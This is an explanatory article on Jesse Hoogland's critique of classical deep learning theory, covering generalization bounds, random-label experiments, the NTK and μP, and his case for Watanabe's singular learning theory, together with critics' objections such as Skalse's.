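# Jesse Hoogland's critique of deep learning theory and his case for singular learning theory

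## The essay and the learning theory it attacks

Jesse Hoogland published the essay *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* on the forum LessWrong on 22 February 2023. It concerns the mathematics of deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, in which a computer adjusts the many numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network usually also does well on examples it was not trained on. Learning theory is the attempt to prove when and why this happens. Hoogland argues that we can learn next to nothing about real networks from most of the existing proofs. He thinks the most likely replacement is singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where different weights can give the same function.

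Hoogland came to learning theory from physics. He wrote the essay in the Winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS, a training programme for research on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), where the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger mentored him. In the same cohort he wrote an enthusiastic explainer of SLT, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. He wrote the essay because he worried that he had settled on SLT too early. He searched the rest of learning theory for other useful ideas and, by his own account, found almost none. He has since acquired a professional stake in SLT as co-founder and executive director of Timaeus, a non-profit that applies it to AI safety, according to the MATS profile *Jesse Hoogland*.

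His survey drew on lecture notes from six teachers, two textbooks, a volume in honour of the statistician Alexey Chervonenkis and many articles. He admits he read them unevenly, but thinks they represent what a student would meet in a typical course on deep learning theory. Courses tend to lag behind research, so the essay's evidence is mostly about the older core of the field, although its title names the whole field. When a reader defended the field in the comments, Hoogland granted that interesting work was going on outside the "classical" part of it, and that much of his argument depended on the word "classical".

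He planned six posts. After the opening essay, a preface would criticise the framework of learning theory, and three posts would take up its traditional divisions: approximation (does any setting of the weights do the job?), generalization (does success on the training data carry over to new data?) and optimization (does training find a good setting?). An epilogue would make the case for SLT. The contents page of the sequence, *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, listed four posts in November 2024:

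- "The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'" (22 February 2023)
- "Empirical risk minimization is fundamentally confused"
- "Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap"
- "Generalization, from thermodynamics to statistical physics" (30 November 2023)

In the third of these, *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, Hoogland still refers readers to an upcoming post on optimization. Neither that post nor the epilogue seems to have appeared.

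### What a generalization bound promises

For a network with a fixed architecture, the weights determine which function it computes, and some settings of the weights give the same function. The set of functions the network can compute is its model class, written F. A loss ℓ is a number that scores a single prediction. For a classifier, the simplest choice is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one.

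Two averages of the loss carry most of the theory. The empirical risk of a function f is its average loss on the n training examples:

Rₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The population risk R(f) is the expected loss over the whole distribution that the examples came from. Anyone can compute the empirical risk, but a user of the network cares about the population risk. The generalization error is the gap between them, |R(f) − Rₙ(f)|. If a classifier mislabels 1% of its training images and would mislabel 4% of all images from the same distribution, its generalization error is three percentage points. A generalization bound is a proven upper limit on this gap, usually in terms of the sample size and some measure of complexity. Classical learning theory is largely the search for bounds that hold for every function in the model class at once.

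The simplest bound covers a model class with finitely many functions, and its proof takes three steps.

When a function is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its empirical risk is an average of n independent losses. If each loss is between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that this average differs from its expected value by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

Training, however, uses the data to choose the function, so the chosen function may happen to suit this particular sample. The theorist therefore requires that no function in the class have a large gap. The probability that at least one does is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most 2|F|·exp(−2nε²), where |F| is the number of functions.

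Finally, set this expression to be no more than a tolerated chance of failure, δ, and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2|F|/δ) / (2ε²)

With that many examples, the gap is below ε for every function in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the data came from.

A network with 100,000 weights is small by modern standards. If the computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the weights have 2 to the power of 3,200,000 possible settings, so the network can represent at most that many functions. The natural logarithm of this number is about 2.2 million. For a gap under 0.1, the denominator 2ε² is 0.02, so the formula requires about 111 million examples. The choice of δ hardly matters, because setting it to 5% adds less than 4 to the 2.2 million. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has only 60,000 training images.

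For 60,000 images, the formula guarantees a gap of at most 4.3. Since the loss never exceeds 1, the gap could not have been larger than 1 anyway, so the theorem is true but rules nothing out. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. With MNIST, the formula guarantees a gap of 0.1 only if the network has no more than 53 weights. In practice, networks with around 100,000 weights trained on those 60,000 images mislabel only a few per cent of new digits.

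No theorist would defend this bound as an account of neural networks. Much of the later work replaces the logarithm of |F| with subtler measures that also work when the class is infinite, but these have not changed the outcome much. The course notes *Foundations of Deep Learning* state that most classical approaches give vacuous bounds for deep networks, and that getting non-vacuous ones is a major challenge. Hoogland was repeating a criticism that was already taught to students in the field.

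### The random-label experiment

Until 2016, theorists had a respectable reply to calculations like this one. They had known since the 1990s that networks can represent very complicated functions for some setting of the weights, but ordinary training might never reach those settings. If training reaches only a small and simple part of the model class, a bound for that part might be tight, and several groups tried to work out in what sense the learned functions were simple.

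Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested the hope directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took the standard image collections CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has more than a million in a thousand categories. They replaced the true labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained standard networks by the standard procedure. Because the pictures no longer gave any clue to their labels, a network could succeed on the training set only by memorising it.

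On CIFAR-10, the networks memorised the random labels perfectly and needed few extra training steps to do so. On ImageNet, a network called Inception V3 reached 95.2% accuracy on random training labels. Networks also fitted inputs that were pure noise. As the experimenters scrambled a larger share of the labels, accuracy on new images fell gradually towards chance. Regularization, the usual set of techniques for discouraging complicated fits, did little to prevent memorisation. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the paper, had helped prove a more hopeful result the year before, on the stability of networks after short training.

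Memorisation of random labels undermines the existing bounds. A network that has memorised random labels in ten categories makes no errors on its training set but is wrong on about 90% of new examples, so its generalization error is about 0.9. Any valid bound that covers this case must be at least that high. If the bound depends only on the model class, or on features of the training procedure that ignore the data, it takes the same value when the labels are true, even if the network then generalizes well. Better mathematics cannot tighten a bound of this type below about 0.9, because the bound does not take the data into account.

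The experiment showed that the size of the model class is not enough to explain why networks generalize when the labels are true, but it did not provide a full explanation. It did not rule out bounds that depend on the data or on the particular weights that training found, and theorists went on to study such bounds. Hoogland offers SLT as an explanation.

### What Hoogland claims

Hoogland opens with the joke that most results in deep learning theory are "not actually deep, about learning, or even theories". He argues that classical theorists start from mistaken assumptions, study the wrong limits, rely on the wrong metrics and pursue the wrong objectives. He does not match each fault to a theorem, but the more detailed list that follows makes most of his targets clear. The wrong metrics are complexity measures that assign a single number to a whole model class. The wrong objective is the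 bound itself, which he thinks researchers use as a "political benchmark" to compete with one another and which yields little insight. The questionable assumptions include those behind guarantees about training. The wrong limits presumably include infinite width, which is the basis of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a description of very wide networks in which training behaves as if the network were linear in its weights.

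Zhang and colleagues' result strongly supports the complaint about metrics, at least for metrics that ignore the data. It somewhat supports the complaint about objectives, since decades of work on bounds had produced so few that are informative about deep networks. It has no bearing on whether the NTK is a poor theory, which needs a separate argument.

Hoogland gives three reasons for preferring SLT. He thinks its theoretical foundations are stronger. It deals with the structure of individual models, whereas classical theory treats the model class as a whole. And it offers a principled way to derive the large-scale properties of the class from that microscopic structure, much as statistical physics derives temperature and pressure from the behavior of molecules. He also predicts that the language of SLT will eventually underpin both mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer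 the computations inside a trained network, and any formal account of sudden changes in what a network can do. These are reasons to expect SLT to succeed, but in February 2023 he did not report any successes.

Hoogland expects a good theory of learning to aid AI safety by helping researchers build interpretability tools and extend them to larger systems, directing them towards more informative experiments, and giving theorists and experimenters a common language. In episode 38.2 of the podcast AXRP, he told Daniel Filan that he hoped SLT would help to tell when a model's score on a safety test predicts its behaviour in use, and to detect that a model is planning to turn on its users. He presented both as distant aims.

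He also lists ways the project could do harm. A good theory might speed up AI capabilities along with safety. Engineers built the first vehicles without a theory of mechanics, he observes, but could not have reached the moon without one. A wrong theory could lead researchers to neglect something important. The subject might also absorb clever people for years to no practical end, a risk he illustrates with string theory. He judges that the benefits outweigh these risks, provided that researchers adopt a policy of discretion once learning theory starts to be useful, which he says it has, fortunately, shown no sign of doing yet.

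Hoogland said he wrote the essay partly to stop other alignment researchers from wasting time on the classical material. He also wanted to provoke correction, on the principle that posting a wrong answer on the internet is the quickest way to get a right one.

### Bounds, explanations and predictions

Commenters promptly corrected Hoogland's essay, but they said little in defense of classical theory. They mainly doubted that singular learning theory, which he prefers, had shown its value. Pessimism about deep learning theory is common among people who know the field. *Quick Paper Review*, which discusses a paper by Simon and colleagues forecasting a scientific theory of deep learning, reports the same pessimism among people who build AI systems and among academics, including some who used to do theory.

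Daniel Paleka thought Hoogland had chosen the wrong audience. Paleka wrote that LessWrong's readers could not assess the technical claims, whereas many strong mathematicians in machine learning theory would gladly criticize them thoroughly if Hoogland submitted a paper to a journal with open reviews. Hoogland replied that he planned a more technical and more diplomatic version.

Ege Erdil raised the broadest objection. He wrote that theories of deep learning had so far mostly rationalised properties people had already observed, which is easy to do, and that he looked forward to any such theory making concrete predictions about cases outside those it was built on.

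Much of the argument depends on the difference between upper bounds, explanations after the fact, and predictions made in advance. An upper bound limits a quantity without giving its value. For example, a proof that a network errs on at most 40% of new images is correct whether the true figure is 39% or 2%. An explanation after the fact derives something that experimenters have already seen. It can be illuminating, but the theorist knew the answer while choosing the assumptions, and rival theories can often be adjusted to give the same answer. A prediction made in advance states a value or a pattern before anyone has measured it, so the measurement can prove the theory wrong.

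Hoogland complains that bounds fall short of explanation. He recommends that theorists spend their time accounting for double descent instead, the observation that as a network grows, its error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again. Experimenters had already documented it, so theorists would be explaining it after the fact. Erdil asked for more than Hoogland had asked of the theorists he criticised.

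A commenter who writes as "interstice" then applied the stricter test to SLT. Interstice agreed that existing theory leaves much to be desired, but held that the gold standard is predicting non-trivial properties of real networks and that SLT, as far as they knew, did not yet meet it. They thought the NTK, which Hoogland had told his readers to "get over", came closer. Interstice wanted SLT pursued alongside several other programmes that looked at least as promising, and saw no case for scrapping the field and starting again. Hoogland conceded that he had not yet presented enough evidence, and answered that this was why the essay was only the first of six parts. The two missing parts, on the NTK and on what makes SLT different, are those in which he would have had to answer the objection directly.

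## The charges against risk, bounds and complexity measures

Hoogland argued for the opening essay's accusations in the posts that followed. The arguments are uneven, and he has largely withdrawn one of them.

### Empirical risk

The second post attacks empirical risk minimization (ERM), the rule of choosing whichever function in the model class has the lowest empirical risk. Hoogland thinks the rule hides the fact that learning is about probabilities. Suppose each label equals some function of the input plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². If the loss is the squared error, the probability that a function f gives to the n training labels satisfies

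−log p(data | f) = (n / 2σ²) · Rₙ(f) + constant

Minimizing the empirical risk is then the same as choosing the function that makes the data most probable. A theorist who starts from the squared error never mentions the noise. Minka (2000) had already objected, in *Empirical Risk Minimization is an incomplete inductive principle*, that ERM ignores how the data arise and amounts to Bayesian decision theory with one particular prior. Hoogland admits that the omission does no harm in practice.

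He also thinks risk is a crude way to compare functions. On a data set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, two classifiers can disagree on every case and still have the same risk, because each is right half the time. Hoogland wants theorists to track other quantities alongside risk, as physicists track pressure and volume alongside energy.

The example becomes weaker as classifiers improve. Wherever two classifiers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so two classifiers with 4% error can disagree on at most 8% of inputs. Hoogland concedes the general point that functions with similar risks near the minimum must resemble each other. The few inputs on which the two classifiers disagree could still matter a great deal for safety, but theorists can already tell the classifiers apart using measures of distance, such as their average disagreement over the data.

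Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on ERM, replied that Hoogland had mistaken the solution of a problem for a framework. ERM solves the problem of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which is to find, from a finite sample, a function that is very likely to be nearly as good as the best in the model class, whatever distribution the data came from. Pathak also argued that a deterministic answer is compatible with a random world, since the best guess about a biased coin is always the more likely side. Pathak cited the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice never to solve a more general problem as a step towards solving a specific one, and thought that modelling the whole distribution of the data would do exactly that. Pathak did grant that PAC learning may be a poor definition of learning, because it requires a guarantee even for the worst possible distribution, and neural networks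 work even in cases where theorists can prove PAC learning impossible.

Hoogland answered that he agreed with everything Pathak had said. He called his own post outdated and a little too eager to provoke, and added that the post on generalization had held up much better. Statisticians still work within ERM. In *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, Van der Laan (2026) develops general bounds on ERM's regret, which is how much worse the chosen function does than the best one available.

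### Approximation

The third post, *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, is about which functions networks can approximate. In 1989 Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, provided the layer is wide enough. The post objects that this property is not unique to networks. Weierstrass proved the same for polynomials in 1885, and a large enough lookup table can also approximate any such function.

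The theorem also doesn't limit how many hidden units a network may need. A table of yes-or-no answers for every black-and-white image of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, has 2^784 entries, or about 10^236. Most functions defined by such tables have no description much shorter than the table. Andrew Barron obtained a more useful result in 1993 by limiting how much the target function oscillates. In his theorem, the number of hidden units needed to reach a squared error of ε is proportional to C²/ε, where C measures the oscillation. But C can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

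Other theorists looked for functions that deep networks can represent with far fewer neurons than shallow ones. The standard example is a sawtooth. Two neurons can compute a single tooth, a line that rises and then falls. Feeding the output into another such pair doubles the number of teeth, so twenty layers, with forty neurons in all, produce a function with about a million straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer gains at most one piece per neuron, so it needs about a million neurons to match this. Hoogland objects that such targets are contrived. Training also seldom finds them. Hanin and Rolnick showed in 2019 that networks typically have far fewer pieces than their architecture allows.

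Hoogland keeps these results because deep networks can build each of the target functions step by step from smaller parts. If a function of 784 binary inputs is a tree of two-input functions, then 783 four-entry tables and a description of how they connect are enough to specify it. The tables have 3,132 entries in total, compared with 10 to the power of 236 for one table of the whole function. Hoogland concludes that depth helps when a task has steps that must run in sequence, and width helps when parts of it can run in parallel. Efficient approximation therefore requires assuming that the functions people care about have this hierarchical structure.

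This is plausible, and it somewhat weakens the charge, since the idea comes from the literature he is criticising. Tomaso Poggio's group proposed in 2017 that compositional structure is the main way networks avoid the exponential scaling. The idea has not become a settled theory. *Wait, you mean many people don't already see things this way?* describes such ideas as scattered across subfields under different names, with rival explanations of generalization still appearing in 2026.

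### Complexity measures

The most serious charge, made in the post on generalization, is against the complexity measures that nearly every generalization bound depends on. A bound is of little use if its complexity measure is wrong.

The older measures describe a whole model class. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways, if the points are not in a row, but cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match coin flips. Give each training input a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, find the function whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average over many sets of flips:

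average over σ of [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

With outputs of +1 and −1, a class that can fit every labelling of the training inputs scores 1, the maximum, and the bound becomes vacuous. The random-label experiment put standard networks at or near that maximum. In an exchange on the page *All of Vinayak Pathak's Comments + Replies*, even Pathak calls VC theory famously bad at explaining modern machine learning. He rejects only the separate accusation that it measures complexity by counting parameters. Hoogland agreed that this accusation applies instead to the Bayesian Information Criterion, a formula for choosing between statistical models.

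Theorists then measured how well an individual trained network withstands disturbance. A classifier has a large margin if its training examples lie far from the boundary between classes, so that small changes to the inputs do not alter its answers. It is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights hardly raise the loss.

Flatness looked promising after Keskar and colleagues reported in 2017 that training on small batches of examples leads to flatter minima, and that flatter minima tend to generalize better. In the same year, Dinh and colleagues pointed out that the measure depends on how one writes the network down. In a network that computes a·max(0, b·x) with a and b both 1, changing a to 10 and b to 0.1 leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the curvature of the squared error in the direction of b by 100. Later researchers devised versions of flatness that such rescaling does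 not affect. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these in 2023 and found that in transformers (the architecture behind language models) trained on larger data sets, flatness correlated weakly with generalization, and sometimes the flatter networks generalized worse. In *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher who works on the theory of training and is sympathetic to it suspects that flatness stands in for some more basic property that nobody has yet identified.

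The best numerical bounds come from PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to a probability distribution over networks. The theorist fixes a distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and training produces another, Q. In a simple version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(Q) ≤ Rₙ(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ]

where R(Q) and Rₙ(Q) are the risks averaged over networks drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved the distribution. With MNIST's 60,000 images and δ at 5%, a KL of 5,000 gives a gap of at most 20 percentage points. To guarantee a gap of one point, the KL would have to be below 3, which leaves room for almost no learning. Sharper versions do better when the training error is near zero, and theorists can also use part of the data to choose P and the rest to compute the bound.

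Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2017 to get non-vacuous bounds for small networks, and others tightened them by compressing the network first. The research group Locus Lab (2019) pointed out on its blog that these bounds apply to a randomised or compressed version of the network, while bounds for the original network remain very large. Hoogland wrote in late 2023 that even on MNIST the best upper bounds on the error were about ten times the actual error of the best networks.

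Bounds for language models have improved since then. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous ones in 2023, and in 2024 extended them to models as large as LLaMA2-70B. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound from three quantities: the number of parameters per token of training text, the variance of the loss, and the error from storing the weights at lower precision. When developers enlarge the model and the data together in the usual proportion, the first quantity stays constant and the other two shrink, so the bound tightens as models grow. This is the best reply to Hoogland's charge. But the bound is still only an upper limit, and language models see most of their training text about once, which already leaves little room for a large gap between training and test loss.

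### When more data makes the bound worse

Many earlier bounds got larger even as networks generalized better. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained small five-layer networks on MNIST samples of increasing size. The error on new digits fell as the sample grew, but several leading bounds rose. Those bounds divide a measure based on the size of the weights by the square root of the number of examples, and the measure grew faster than the square root.

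They also proved that uniform convergence, which seeks a bound that covers every function in the class at once, cannot work in some settings. The proof uses a linear classifier whose inputs have a few coordinates that reveal the label and a very large number that contain only random noise. After one training step, the classifier has learned the signal and stored the sum of the noise from its training examples. The noise in a new example barely overlaps with the stored noise, so the classifier labels it correctly.

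Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a new set that is exactly as probable, because the noise is symmetric. On each example in the new set, the noise stored in the classifier opposes the signal and, with suitable magnitudes, outweighs it. The classifier therefore gets every example in this set wrong, while making almost no errors on fresh data. A uniform bound has to cover this combination of classifier and dataset too, so it can never fall much below 100%.

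Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of slightly different radius. It classified new points well. When they moved each training point onto the other sphere and switched its label, the network got every one wrong, because its decision boundary bulged around the training points. They suggest that training produces boundaries that are simple on a large scale but intricate close to the training data, and that the intricate part ruins the bounds.

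LawrenceC, writing on LessWrong in *The other paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), called the result devastating for the theory that followed the random-label experiment. That is fair for uniform convergence, with some qualifications. The proof concerns bounds on the gap between training and test error in both directions, so it might not apply to a bound that only limits how far test error can exceed training error. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that it does apply to many existing one-sided PAC-Bayes bounds, and later attempts have had little practical success. One of the paper's reviewers at the NeurIPS conference (2019) observed that other training methods might generalize just as well and still satisfy uniform convergence.

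### Infinite width

Hoogland's complaint that theorists take the wrong limits is aimed largely at the NTK, which has a real defect and some real successes. It replaces the network by its linear approximation around the initial weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) acts as a fixed list of features of the input x, and training only sets the weight of each feature. With squared error and small steps, theorists can solve this problem exactly. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), the solution accurately predicts the average test error of linearised networks and helps explain why they favour simple functions. It also reproduces double descent, which Hoogland urged theorists to explain.

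The defect is that the features never change. If a network adds together the outputs of N hidden neurons and multiplies the sum by 1/√N, a training step moves each neuron's weights by an amount of order 1/√N. The combined effect on the output is of order N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1, so the network does learn. But with 10,000 neurons, each has moved by only about a hundredth of its original size, so it still responds to the same patterns. Real networks develop new features during training, and linearised ones often need far more data because they can't. *NTK/GP models of neural nets can't learn features* describes the NTK as a decent first approximation on simple tasks and a worse one on harder tasks that depend on learned features.

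Features can still change at infinite width. If the network multiplies the sum by 1/N, and the learning rate rises to compensate, each neuron moves by an amount of order 1. The effect on the output is still N × 1/N × 1 = 1, but now the neurons can turn towards patterns in the data. Theorists call this the mean-field limit because they follow the distribution of neurons rather than individual ones. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by training a network of 200 neurons on a function generated by three. When they scaled the output down, the weights grew and gathered around the three original directions. The weights hardly moved when they scaled it up, although the loss still fell.

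Several groups worked out the mean-field limit around 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. Greg Yang and his collaborators extended it to deep networks in a series of papers called Tensor Programs. They studied how the initial weights and learning rates should change with width, and found that whenever the network neither blows up nor stops learning, its features either stay frozen, as in the NTK, or evolve. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, makes them evolve as much as possible.

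Engineers have to choose the learning rate and similar settings before training, and under the standard recipe the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider. Under μP it should stay nearly constant, so an engineer can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. Yang and colleagues confirmed this in 2022 by tuning a model with 40 million parameters and transferring the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run.

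This is the strongest counterexample to Hoogland's pessimism, and it predates his essay. Theorists used an infinite-width limit to make a prediction about finite networks, and the prediction held. The limit does not fully explain the success, since real networks are much narrower than the theory assumes. Simon and colleagues say researchers are still working out why the best settings stabilise so quickly as width increases.

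Simon and colleagues draw on results like this to argue more broadly that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, a theory that predicts average quantities during training as physics predicts the pressure of a gas. One of their examples is the sharpness of the loss, meaning its greatest curvature in any direction. For a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so training becomes unstable once h exceeds 2/η. When experimenters train real networks on the full data set at each step, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and stays near that value. Theorists can now explain much of why it stops there, but not why it climbs. They also cannot yet predict from first principles how fast a model's loss falls as the model grows.

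Simon and colleagues largely agree with Hoogland about bounds, preferring accurate average-case predictions to worst-case guarantees. They regard SLT as an approach with the same goal as theirs but different tools.

LawrenceC's *Quick Paper Review* argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained known facts. It treats μP as the notable exception, but adds that researchers can also find such scaling rules by experiment or from a toy model, and that engineers LawrenceC had spoken to did not find the academic theory useful for large language models. Days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC partly retracted this. LawrenceC had thought of μP as the work of one brilliant individual, but had since learned that Yang drew on earlier research at Google Brain into how signals pass through random networks. Deep learning theory therefore had at least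 one tradition that had made cumulative progress and confirmed predictions. LawrenceC used to suggest SLT, among other things, to mathematically minded newcomers, but would now suggest starting with mean-field theory and Tensor Programs.

The retraction did not cover uniform convergence or the older PAC-Bayes bounds. LawrenceC still considers both badly damaged, and the evidence supports that view. Hoogland's criticism of complexity measures for whole model classes stands, and his doubts about flatness have held up well. Universal approximation is as uninformative as he claims. His attack on risk amounts to a point Pathak conceded, that PAC learning is a poor definition of what networks do. His complaint about limits is correct for the NTK as an account of feature learning, but not for infinite-width theory as a whole. None of the work on μP explains why trained networks generalize, which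 is the question Hoogland expects SLT to answer.

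## Singular learning theory and whether it explains generalization

Hoogland's explanation of why networks generalize starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Parameter counts don't reflect this. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, doesn't change the output. If the neurons are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, the rescaling that undermined simple measures of flatness doesn't change it either. These symmetries exist everywhere in weight space, but in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland is more interested in symmetries that exist only at particular settings. For example, when a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output.

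This freedom breaks a standard approximation. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and updates it with data to get a posterior. Statisticians usually treat the loss near the best weights as a bowl and the posterior there as a Gaussian. If the loss stays constant in some direction, the bowl has no curvature in that direction and the Gaussian would have to be infinitely wide. Models in which this happens are called singular. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) gives an equivalent condition using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a model's predictions change as its weights move. In a singular model, this matrix is zero along some directions.

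Sumio Watanabe and his students developed the theory over about twenty years. When AXRP interviewed the mathematician Daniel Murfet in 2024 (*Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*), he had spent three or four years working out what the theory implies for deep learning.

### The learning coefficient

Watanabe replaces the number of weights with the learning coefficient, λ. Take all the settings whose loss is within t of the minimum, and let V(t) be their volume under the prior. For small t,

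V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (log 1/t)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that usually matters much less than λ. Apart from the logarithm, halving t divides the volume by 2^λ. Murfet therefore reads λ as a price in bits, the amount of extra information needed to move from a nearly correct setting to a more nearly correct one.

Two loss functions show the difference. Each depends on two weights between 0 and 1 and has a minimum of zero.

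- If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below t fill a quarter of a disc of radius √t. The area is πt/4, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is w₁²w₂², it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form two edges of the square that meet at a corner. The area with loss below t is √t · (1 + log(1/√t)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The areas where the loss is below 0.0001 are about 0.00008 and 0.056, so the second is roughly 700 times as large as the first. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 divides the first area by 100 but the second by only about 7.

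Each weight in the bowl contributes 1/2 to λ, so a regular (non-singular) model with d weights has λ = d/2. Singularities can only lower this. The explainer *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* therefore argues that λ is the correct measure of a singular model's effective dimension. A model can have a low λ without any flat direction. For example, the loss w⁴ has a single best setting, but rises so slowly near it that λ is 1/4.

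### Free energy and the trade-off

The free energy F of a region of weights is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the region assigns to the data. After n examples, a setting whose loss is K above the minimum has its probability reduced by a factor of e^(−nK), so only settings with K below about 1/n still count. Their volume is about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n. Adding the loss L of the best weights in the region gives

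F ≈ nL + λ log n

A Bayesian learner assigns the highest probability to the region with the lowest free energy. When λ = d/2, the free energy formula reduces to the Bayesian Information Criterion, which adds a penalty for every weight.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5. Region B fits better, with a loss of 0.09, but has λ = 50. At 10,000 samples, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 100 units relative to A's, but its extra complexity raises it by 414, so the learner strongly favours A. It favours B only after about 48,600 samples. The odds shift abruptly, from more than 8,000 to 1 in favour of A a thousand samples before that point to more than 8,000 to 1 in favour of B a thousand samples after it.

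Hoogland compares such a switch to a phase transition in physics, where a small change in temperature turns water to ice. His later post on generalization takes its title, "from thermodynamics to statistical physics", from the same analogy. In both a gas and a Bayesian learner, minimizing free energy means balancing low energy against the number of microscopic arrangements that achieve it.

The theory also predicts how well the learner does on new data. The expected loss on the next example is the amount by which one more example raises the free energy, and the slope of λ log n is λ/n. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré stresses that this is a statement about the average case:

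expected excess loss ≈ λ/n

The formula is an approximate equality that becomes exact as n grows, whereas classical theory gives an upper limit. A regular model with 100,000 weights has λ = 50,000, so with MNIST's 60,000 images the formula would give an excess loss of 0.83. That is large, since guessing blindly among ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3. If λ were 600, the excess would be 0.01. A large network can therefore, in principle, generalize well if its λ is small.

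The quantity compares the learner with the best possible predictor, whereas engineers measure generalization error by comparing training loss with test loss. The quantity is also defined for a learner that averages its predictions over the whole posterior. For a single network drawn at random from the posterior, λ + ν replaces λ, where ν is the singular fluctuation. In January 2023 Hoogland listed the mismatch between the two measures as a "pretty valid" objection, though he was optimistic about resolving it.

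Watanabe's theorems assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and that the network stays the same size as the number of examples goes to infinity. They also assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, or at least satisfies a weaker technical condition. Finally, they assume that the loss is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. ReLU networks violate this last condition, but Hoogland thought the violation was unimportant.

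### Skalse's objection

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked on generalization, published the most detailed criticism in November 2023. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain why neural networks generalize. The argument runs:

1. To understand how a learner generalizes, one must understand its inductive bias, meaning which functions it favours among those that fit the data.
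2. For a Bayesian learner, the prior over the weights and the map from weights to functions determine this bias.
3. SLT abstracts away from both the prior and the map.
4. SLT therefore cannot explain generalization.

Skalse's target is a chain of equivalences in Hoogland's explainer that runs from complex singularities to fewer parameters, to simpler functions, to better generalization. Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that a region with low λ computes a simple function. Skalse illustrates this with a learner that has 15 weights and fits polynomials:

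f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the single data point (1, 1). Most people would guess the constant 1. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more of the weights can vary without changing the function, so the learner is biased towards the complicated answer.

The arithmetic does not quite support this. If the data cover enough values of x to fix all five coefficients, the loss is roughly the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients, and each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ. A product of weights that has to equal zero adds 1/2 however many weights it contains, as w₁²w₂² did on the unit square. In this case, all five functions therefore have λ = 5/2. The learner still favors x⁴, but only because of the multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant.

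A small change repairs the example. If f(x) = a·x⁴ + b²c², then λ is 3/4 for the function x⁴ and 1 for the constant function 1, so the function with the lower λ is not always the simpler one. Murfet was unsure which function had the lower λ in the original polynomial, but agreed that someone could construct a model with the property Skalse wanted.

The third premise is more doubtful. As Foré objected, λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map from weights to functions, so calculating it requires the map. But Watanabe's theorems hold for any map that meets their conditions, good or bad. They describe what follows from a low λ, but give no reason to expect one when a neural network learns from photographs or text. *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error*, a forum answer sympathetic to the theory, also concedes that SLT shows how a prior over weights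 translates into a prior over functions, but not why the resulting prior suits real-world data.

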